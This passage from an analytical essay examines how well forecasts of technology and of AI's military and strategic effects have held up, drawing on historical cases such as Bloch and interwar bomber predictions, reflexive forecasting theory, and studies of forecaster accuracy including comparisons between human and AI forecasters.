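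- *Capable AI can help with its own adoption.* People can give it instructions in ordinary language, much as they would a junior colleague, so it needs less special integration than older software did. More advanced AI could work out how to fit itself into an organisation, and might even persuade officials to cut red tape.

AI has spread quickly, but its use within firms remains limited. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they used generative AI, at work or at home, by May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI has spread faster than most technologies in history. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that only 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in any business function between November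 2025 and January 2026. More than half of these firms used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, and firms expected overall adoption to reach just 22% within six months.

Where people do use AI, it often helps. Studies gathered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, though large job losses had not appeared in overall employment data. Users' impressions are a poor guide to such gains. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but an army that judges a new system by its officers' opinions could be misled in the same way.

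These surveys can't show what much more capable AI would do. Sarma and colleagues note that both sides would expect slow gains in the early years, since electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that they will continue as those of earlier technologies did.

The strongest recent evidence for the AI Futures Project's view comes from AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR later found that help from AI probably accounts for most of the speedup at Anthropic, which makes their claim look overconfident. They had conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved. But AI companies are among the easiest places for AI to spread,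 because they employ experts in the technology, face little regulation, and do most of their work on computers.

AI can write a procurement document or redesign a sensor in an afternoon, but someone still has to manufacture thousands of sensors, lay them on the seabed and train naval crews who trust the results. The AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts show that the department wants the technology, but buying it is an early step in diffusion. An analyst who knew the capability trend exactly would still have to estimate separately how long each later step takes.

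### Opponents respond

Armed forces, unlike a firm adopting electric motors, use technology against people who are trying to defeat it. The strategist Edward Luttwak built a theory around this difference in *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987). Suppose an army can advance along a wide, direct road or a narrow, winding one. The wide road is better in peacetime, but in war the defender probably expects the attacker to take it, so the narrow road may be the better choice precisely because it is the worse road. Luttwak calls this the *paradoxical logic* of strategy. The advantage can reverse again if the defender anticipates this reasoning and guards the narrow road.

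A machine's effect can change even when its capability does not. From 1943 many British bombers carried a small radar called Monica, which warned the crew when an aircraft approached from behind. The radar continued to work as designed, but German engineers built a receiver that picked up its transmissions, and night fighters used the receiver to find the bombers in the dark. The British learned of this in July 1944, when a German night fighter landed at one of their airfields by mistake, and they removed Monica from their aircraft.

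A similar reversal could happen with an AI system for tracking submarines. If it listens for a particular pattern of sound, a rival can build cheap decoys that produce that pattern, and a program that recognises the pattern more reliably will also follow the decoys more reliably. Danzig gives the example of systems for detecting a germ-warfare attack, which look for a short list of known pathogens. An attacker who can modify pathogens therefore has good reason to use one that isn't on the list.

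A technology can still give one side an advantage, though Luttwak's logic, taken too far, would imply otherwise. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and modern rifles killed around 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. The Sudanese could not obtain comparable weapons and had no time to develop tactics to compensate. An opponent needs knowledge, resources and time to respond, and an analyst can investigate each of these. Danzig notes that the Soviet Union was an unusually predictable rival because its huge bureaucracy changed course slowly. An analyst today could ask how many years a navy needs to make its submarines quieter, and whether the sensors would be in place before then.

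Other countries also respond. In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes international politics as a system, in which a change in one relationship alters others and the whole behaves in ways nobody could predict by studying the members one at a time. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Its leaders expected Britain to become more accommodating, since a war with Germany would leave the Royal Navy too weak to face France and Russia. They assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with both. Instead, Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and built more battleships of its own, so the fleet left Germany less secure even though its ships were excellent.

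Danzig quotes a US military command's summary of how the world looked from London. In 1900 a British strategist was watching France, Britain's age-old enemy. By 1910 France was an ally and Germany was the enemy. Nobody could have predicted this change from a forecast of naval gunnery. Similarly, if AI made submarines easier to find, a state might lose confidence in its hidden missiles and build more warheads. A third state would then feel obliged to match them, even though nobody had aimed a sensor at it.

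### Bloch and the stalemate of 1914

Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. With smokeless powder, firing no longer gave away a rifleman's position. Magazine rifles were accurate at many hundreds of metres, and artillery fired faster and farther than before. After examining these weapons closely, Bloch concluded that soldiers crossing open ground would be shot down long before they reached a defender in a trench. He told an English interviewer that everybody would be entrenched in the next war, and that the spade would be as important to a soldier as his rifle.

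This was a remarkably good forecast of what the technology would do on the battlefield. By the end of 1914 opposing trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea, and for more than three years no offensive in the west moved them far.

Bloch's main conclusion was political. He argued that a war between the great powers would drag on until trade stopped, food ran short, governments went bankrupt and revolution broke out. He concluded that war had become impossible except as suicide, and he hoped rulers would see this and give it up. They went to war anyway and fought for over four years.

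Bloch was wrong partly because governments adapted. They borrowed, raised taxes, printed money, rationed food and converted civilian factories to make shells, on a scale that few people in 1898 thought possible. He was partly right, since revolutions did bring down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies, but only after years of fighting that he had expected economic collapse to prevent. Armies adapted as well. By 1918 they had combined short surprise bombardments, small groups of infantry, tanks and aircraft to break through trench lines, and the front began to move again.

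Many generals agreed with Bloch that a long war would be ruinous, but while he expected peace, they concluded that they had to win a short war by attacking at once. The German plan of 1914 called for defeating France in about six weeks. Every major European army already had the rifles, so diffusion was not the problem here. Even an analyst who knew everything about those rifles would have had to work out separately what governments would do once they understood the weapons.

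### The bomber

In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that fleets of bombers would win wars by attacking cities until civilians forced their governments to surrender. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." In 1937 British officials estimated that a 60-day German air offensive might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. They assumed about 50 casualties per ton of bombs, a rate they took from a small number of German raids on Britain during the First World War.

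The technical part of the forecast was reasonable. Bombers were gaining range and carrying heavier loads, and in 1932 some were nearly as fast as the fighters sent to stop them. Nobody had a working system for spotting them far enough away to intercept them. During the eight months of night raids on Britain in 1940 and 1941, most German bombers did get through. The raids killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly a fourteenth of the number that officials had expected to die in two months. Morale did not collapse, and Britain did not surrender.

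One mistake was to assume that an air force able to reach a city could also hit what it aimed at. In August 1941, an official study of photographs taken by British bombers found that only one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The Royal Air Force took years more to develop the navigation aids, training and specialised crews needed to find a blacked-out factory at night.

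Another mistake was to confuse getting through once with getting through repeatedly. If defenders shoot down 5% of the bombers on each raid, 95% survive each time, which seems to support Baldwin, but after 20 raids without replacements only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original force is left. When the Americans attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in October 1943, they lost 60 of 291 bombers. At that rate, about half the force would be gone after three raids. The Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts.

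Baldwin also left out how defenders would respond. In February 1935, British scientists first demonstrated that radio could detect aircraft. By the summer of 1940, Britain had a chain of radar stations, linked by telephone to control rooms that directed fast new fighters. The radar was not especially advanced, and much of its value came from the organisation around it. Attackers adapted too. Early in 1944, American fighters with extra fuel tanks began to escort bombers all the way to Berlin, and the German fighter force suffered losses it could not replace. A forecast of "the effect of the bomber" would have been different in 1932, 1940, 1943 and 1944, even for much the same kind of aircraft.

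The bomber's supporters could say they were early, since Japan surrendered days after two atomic bombs were dropped in August 1945. Historians still disagree about how much the surrender owed to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war. The next generation of planners overcorrected. The Diplomat's *Imagination, Probability, and War* describes how American and Soviet theorists in the 1950s assumed that any war between their countries would involve nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The two sides built nuclear torpedoes, artillery shells, depth charges and a nuclear bazooka that endangered its own crew. This time the weapons worked, armies adopted them and staffs wrote war plans around them. But no one has used one in battle, because of the danger of escalation and fallout, and precision-guided weapons later took over many of their tasks.

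### A ballot in Florida

Some outcomes depend on details too small for any forecaster to include. Danzig's example is the "butterfly ballot" that Palm Beach County, Florida, used in the 2000 presidential election. Its confusing layout apparently led roughly 2,000 people who meant to vote for Al Gore to vote for Pat Buchanan. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. Danzig doubts that Gore would have invaded Iraq. If that is right, one county official's poor design decision was a necessary cause of a war, and no analyst of military power in 1999 could have accounted for it.

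The political scientist Frank Harvey disputes the last link in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011). He argues that Gore and his advisers were hawkish about Iraq, and that the intelligence, the mood after the attacks of September 2001 and pressure from Congress would probably have led a Gore administration to war as well. Nobody can rerun the election to test this. A more general objection is that large outcomes often don't depend on particular accidents, because many different routes lead to them. For example, American forces would have been by far the strongest in the world in 2003 whoever was president.

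If two rival states have a 5% chance each year of stumbling into a war through a crisis, the chance that they fight at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Preventing one crisis hardly changes that total, provided that the rivalry continues and new crises keep coming. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that there would be a war without knowing when it would start or which crisis would cause it.

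The First World War may be an example, since Europeans had discussed a great war for decades but its timing still surprised them. Danzig cites the historian Niall Ferguson's finding that bond prices, which ought to fall when investors expect a major war, did not drop significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Danzig also quotes a comparison of the war's victims to people living on a fault line who know that an earthquake is possible.

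Some of AI's strategic effects probably depend on large, slow causes and others on small ones. Which countries have the most computing power and the most engineers will depend on years of investment, and no single election or accident is likely to change it much. But whether a leader fires first during one tense week because a new system seems to have located the country's submarines may depend on who holds the office and whether a particular officer believes what the screen shows. One such decision is enough for nuclear deterrence to fail, so a forecaster can't assume that the small causes will average out.

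### When a forecast changes the outcome

A weather forecast has no influence on the rain, but forecasts about people can alter what people do. This is *reflexivity*, the influence of a published forecast on the outcome it describes. Write *x* for the published forecast and *R*(*x*) for what actually happens once people have read it and responded. The forecast is correct only if

R(x) = x

Some social scientists used to think that accurate public forecasts of human behaviour were impossible because people would always react to them and make them wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can exist. They assumed that the forecaster could predict the outcome in private and knew how people would react to each possible announcement. Under these assumptions, at least one correct public forecast exists if the quantity being forecast lies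 between fixed limits and a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election forecasts, also in 1954.

The proof is short for a single quantity between 0 and 1. The difference *R*(*x*) − *x* can't be negative at *x* = 0, because *R*(0) is at least 0, and it can't be positive at *x* = 1, because *R*(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some *x* from 0 to 1. At that *x*, called a *fixed point*, the forecast is correct.

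Here is an invented example. An institute publishes a forecast of the share of a navy's submarine patrols that rivals will detect next year. The more alarming the forecast, the more precautions the captains take:

R(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x

If the institute forecasts that rivals will detect none of the patrols, captains relax and rivals detect 80%. If it forecasts 80%, captains take so much care that rivals detect only 0.8 − 0.48 = 32%. A forecast *x* comes true when it equals the resulting detection rate, *R*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. Solving 0.8 − 0.6*x* = *x* gives *x* = 0.5, so if the institute forecasts 50%, captains take just enough care that rivals detect 50%.

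An institute that didn't know the formula might still find the correct forecast by publishing each year's result as the next year's forecast. After a first forecast of 80%, the results would be 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and the error would shrink by 40% each time. This works only because the captains' reaction to each extra point in the forecast reduces detections by less than a point. If it reduced them by more than a point, the errors would grow, even though a correct forecast still existed.

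Continuity is the assumption that fails most often in war. Suppose that an intelligence agency publicly announces whether an enemy will attack in the north or the south. The defender moves its troops to the place named, and the attacker, who has also read the announcement, goes to the other:

R(north) = south and R(south) = north

Neither announcement can come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem doesn't apply, because the attacker can only choose north or south.

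The agency could announce a probability instead. If it gives the north a 60% chance, the defender puts most of its troops there and the attacker is certain to go south. If it gives the north 40%, the attacker is certain to go north. Only a forecast of exactly 50% can be correct, and only if the attacker chooses at random, such as by tossing a coin. So a correct public forecast may exist, but it doesn't help the defender decide where to put its troops.

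Real attackers care about more than surprise. If the north has the only harbour large enough to supply an army, the attacker may go there even after the announcement, and the forecast will be correct. In 1944 the Germans expected the main Allied landing near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies encouraged this belief and landed in Normandy, accepting a longer crossing in return for weaker defences. Secrecy can also keep a forecast correct. If an agency tells only its own commanders where it expects the attack, the attacker has nothing to react to unless troop movements reveal the forecast.

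The interwar forecasts about bombers were public, and governments reacted to them. Fear of an immediate attack on London was one reason British leaders were reluctant to risk war over Czechoslovakia in 1938. The same fear helped persuade them to pay for radar and fighters and to prepare to evacuate children from cities, which made the predicted catastrophe less likely. A forecaster who had warned of 600,000 deaths could fairly say that fewer people died partly because of the warning. This makes such forecasts hard to judge afterwards, since a predicted disaster may fail to happen because people acted on the warning or because the forecast was wrong.

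### Moore's law and forecasts of an AI race

Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". People who believed it had a reason to make it true. Different companies design chips, build the machines that print them and write the software that needs them, and each must commit money years before the others finish. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s, so every firm could see what the others were likely to have ready and when. Companies expected to fall behind if they planned for slower progress.

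In the equation, *R*(*x*) was close to *x* over a range of growth rates. If the industry had agreed on doubling every 30 months instead of every 24, firms might well have planned for that and achieved it. Shared belief could not have made transistor counts double every month, but several forecasts within the range could have come true, so the success of this one is weak evidence that physics or economics fixed the pace in advance. It is also a poor precedent for trends that no industry is trying to keep on schedule, or that an opponent is trying to disrupt.

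Forecasts of an AI race could be self-fulfilling in a similar way. When analysts announce that a rival state will soon have a decisive lead, a government may spend more and relax safety rules to keep up, and the rival may do the same in response. Each then sees its fears confirmed by the other's actions. Sarma and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which some of the companies that invest most in AI also make the boldest claims about how soon it will transform the world. Their investment therefore doesn't independently confirm their forecasts.

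Self-fulfilling forecasts are also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose that two rivals' spending on military AI grows next year by

R(x) = 10 + 0.8x

per cent, where *x* is the growth that a respected institute forecasts. The numbers are again invented. The correct forecast is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50%. If the first number is really 12 instead of 10, the correct forecast becomes 60%, so a difference of two points in the starting conditions has become ten. With the submarine captains, whose reactions worked against the forecast, raising the first number by two percentage points would move the answer by only 1.25. Uncertainty about how far each state would go on its own therefore matters much more in a race.

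A race forecast can also make itself wrong by changing what governments do. Governments that believe it might agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles in 1972. A state that expects to lose might sabotage its rival's data centres, a danger that Pruet and colleagues examined by modelling a leader and a permanent laggard. States can also overreact. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to gain a large lead in long-range missiles. In 1961 the Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful ready to fire, while the United States had begun the build-up that gave it a large lead.

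The capability forecast could be the same in all these cases. To choose between them, the analyst needs a view of *R*, which means knowing who will read the forecast, what they can do about it, and whether they want it to come true.

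## How accurate past forecasts of technology and security have been

British officials expected bombing to kill 600,000 people, and historians remember the forecast because it was wrong in an instructive way. Such cases can't show how often forecasts succeed. To find that out, researchers collect many forecasts, define success and score them all. The success rates they report for technology forecasts alone range from 14% to 89%, and much of the difference comes from their scoring rules.

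### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002, and *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes his method. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true were rated 1 if remarkable and 2 if good, while 3 meant "not yet", 4 simply wrong and 5 absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were.

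This rule mixes whether something happened with how impressive the prediction was. Suppose four of eight judges say "not yet" (a score of 3) and the other four think the innovation has arrived. If those four call the prediction remarkable (1), the average is 2 and the forecast passes. If they call it good (2), the average is 2.5 and it fails. Judges often disagreed in this way about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

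The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts in Albright's study were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to computing's trend of falling costs and rising capability, which was already visible in 1967 and which the forecasters could extrapolate.

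It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. But it is lower than Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. Even on a milder reading he considers, in which they gave each innovation a chance of perhaps 65% to 90%, they were overconfident.

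### Getting the date right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule. Each forecast named the year of a technological event, and it succeeded if the error was no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made five years ahead could be wrong by up to a year and a half, and one made 15 years ahead by up to four and a half years. About 38% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those made further ahead.

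The rule tests timing, so a forecast fails if the technology arrives too early, just as it does if the technology never arrives. The allowed error grows in proportion to the forecast's horizon, so the drop to 14% doesn't come from holding long forecasts to the same margin in years as short ones. Fye and colleagues also excluded, as outliers, the few forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years.

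### Military technology in 2020

Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti, its director, studied those longer horizons. They took 81 statements about technology from five descriptions, written in the 1990s, of what war would look like in 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. One statement was that a robot vehicle would serve as a scout, and another was that swarms of armed drones would destroy many ground targets.

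Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each covering only the fields they knew. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors and to published evidence. The overall score was 0.76. The scientists did the scoring in 2018, two years before the forecast period ended, which if anything lowered the score.

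Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if someone anywhere in the developed world had tested and qualified a complete system, put one on sale or begun to use one experimentally, even if no army had bought it in quantity. They chose this standard to measure technical progress alone, because whether an army fields a weapon depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Their 76% figure therefore covers the first two steps of the chain from capability to political outcome, the measured capability and the working system.

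Kott and Perconti also reworded the forecasts as definite predictions, changing "It is possible, if research goes well, that this will be available" to "this will be available". A writer who had called something possible got full credit if it arrived and none if it didn't, so the study can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Kott and Perconti left out strategic questions; nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; purely naval and air technologies; and anything too vague to judge. They remark that many of their sources' forecasts about the conduct of military operations seemed exceptionally prescient, but they did not score those forecasts.

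Some of the 81 statements were easy to get right. One, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets, but the US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator during the Kosovo war in 1999. Other statements contradict each other. One is that an aircraft will have a laser that can destroy other aircraft, and another is that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

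Forecasts of information technologies again scored higher, averaging 0.87 against 0.65 for technologies with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Sensing scored 0.95, the highest of any category. That is encouraging for forecasts of AI-aided sensors, but naval technology was excluded, so the score covers no undersea sensors.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. In the original study, 81% of statements were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. The 89% figure uses a very generous test, since a weapon can remain promising for decades without working.

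Kott (2019) argues from these results in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that armies should forecast technology systematically, and that the US Army should have foreseen in the 1990s that its ambitious Future Combat Systems programme was decades too early. But an average accuracy of 76% doesn't show which forecasts will fail. If a programme needs five new technologies, each with an independent 76% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.76⁵, or about 25%.

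Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that forecasters in the 1990s failed to predict, though they acknowledge that such omissions are as serious as wrong predictions. Under their scoring, a cautious forecaster who made ten safe predictions and missed every technology that transformed warfare would have scored 100%.

The same forecast can succeed under one rule and fail under another. Suppose someone predicts in 2000 that robot scouts will arrive in 2020. A prototype passes its tests in 2009, and the share of armies using robot scouts reaches 30% in 2031. The forecast succeeds under Kott and Perconti's rule but fails under Fye's, because the prototype came before the allowed period began in 2014. TechCast, a forecasting project, uses a third rule for civilian technologies, which dates arrival from 30% adoption. The scouts are 11 years late under that rule.

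### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting tournaments

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock became curious about expertise in the 1980s, when highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock studied 284 experts and published the study as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He mostly asked them how likely it was that something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay the same, with the three probabilities adding up to 100%.

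This format provides a baseline that the technology studies lack. Someone who knows nothing can give each outcome a probability of one third, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The average expert did little better than this baseline, and did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent rates of change. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read experts from other fields. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field, while those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

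From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Teams competed to answer hundreds of questions about world politics, most of which were resolved within a year. Tetlock and his colleagues entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers made nearly a million forecasts. The most accurate volunteers became known as *superforecasters*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the term mainly for people who finished in the top 2% in a year of the tournament, and cites evidence that they stayed unusually accurate in later years, which luck alone would not have produced.

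The tournament averaged Brier scores over all the days a question was open. This rewarded people who updated quickly on news, as well as those who predicted outcomes early. Someone who moved from 50% to 95% three weeks before an election result became official could earn a good score. A planner choosing a submarine design for the 2060s has to decide long before such late evidence is available.

Much larger collections of short-range forecasts also look fairly reliable. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, in EconoTimes, describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

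### Overconfidence among national security officials

The people who advise governments are rarely superforecasters. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners who were attending staff colleges. They made 63,130 estimates of how likely particular statements were to be true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events.

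Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

They did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. The Brier formula shows how. If 57% of a set of statements are true and an official says 90% for each, her average score is

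0.57 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.354

If she said 57% instead, her score would be 0.245. Friedman found that 96% of officials would have improved their scores by making every judgment less certain.

Officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should sum to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they summed to 110%. An official who is asked only whether AI will expose a rival's submarines may therefore overestimate the chance. Friedman recommends asking about several possibilities at once.

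Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). This is a useful gain for so little effort, but they still did worse than someone would by answering 50% to every question.

The survey measured quick intuition, and officials would work harder on a real decision. Some intelligence agencies also do much better. Mandel and Barnes, whose work Friedman cites, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts on the Middle East and found them underconfident. Miller found that American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were at first quite overconfident but improved over time. The difficulty of the questions matters too, because people look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. No one can say whether Friedman's questions were as hard as those officials face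 at work. The officials he surveyed were even more overconfident about the future than about the present, but he warns that the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

### What forecasters expected from AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. Four of these were about AI capabilities: scores on three benchmarks and the year AI would win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

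| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Language models improved faster than people had expected, which raised all four results, so the four errors are not independent. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

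Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across the resolved questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. The most accurate forecasters did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so accuracy on short-term questions could not be used to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

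The Institute's later panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public has made forecasts since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts, his own and those of company leaders with 18 months of progress. Most panellists expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models passed that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July.

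Mathematics surprised forecasters most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that its experts expected faster progress, giving AI a 60% chance of success with a Millennium problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

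He says he erred partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something midway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as trivial, when it may reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Company leaders came closest in Todd's review, and were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which holds prominent public predictions to their deadlines, found that only one of five had come true. Its failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions, chosen for being loud, are far too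 few to settle the matter. But a prediction that comes true a year late is a failure under the ledger's rule and roughly a success under Todd's. (The authors of *AI 2027* graded their own scenario by its pace, which they put at first at about 65% of what they had written.)

Progress also sped up during Todd's 18 months, which favours the most optimistic forecasters. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, summarised by the funder Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting faster progress than occurred. The direction of the error seems to change, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant bias.

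Most forecasters were right about some downstream consequences. They expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Predicting little change is often easy, but many commentators wrongly expected large effects.

### People against AI systems

AI systems now make forecasts too. Metaculus pits a team of ten professional human forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. They are typically about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus takes the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions and compares the two. On such a question the bots' score is

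100 × ln(b / h)

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which on yes-or-no questions corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the human team led the bot team by 0.26 points per question in the latest round. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

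The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 on the Institute's own benchmark. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters had expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. The Institute adjusts for this but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

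ForecastBench also shows some forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. *The copier line*, an analysis of these market questions, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price is an excellent strategy on such questions, but there is no deep market on whether AI will undermine deterrence by 2045, so forecasters have no price worth copying. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals the best people on ordinary questions but says researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts.

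### Whether accuracy falls along the chain

The studies in the table have too little in common to establish that accuracy falls at each step from capability to strategic effect, even though forecasts of technologies scored 76% and forecasts of political outcomes were near chance.

| Study | Subject | Time ahead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% pass |
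| Fye and colleagues | Dated technological events | Up to 10 years; 11 or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | About 38%; 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 land-warfare technologies | 20 to 30 years | A qualified system exists anywhere | 76% |
| Tetlock | Political and economic outcomes | Mostly a few years | Probability score against equal odds | Little better than equal odds |
| Friedman | Mostly present facts about security | Mostly none | Brier score (always saying 50% gives 0.25) | 0.280 |
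| Forecasting Research Institute | Four AI capabilities | About 3 years | Probability given to the outcome | 9.7% and 24.6% on average |

The 76% and 14% figures are both for technology forecasts, so the choice of rule can change the result at least as much as the supposed drop in accuracy from technology to politics. The percentage of statements that came true can't be compared with a Brier score, because it doesn't account for how likely each statement was to come true.

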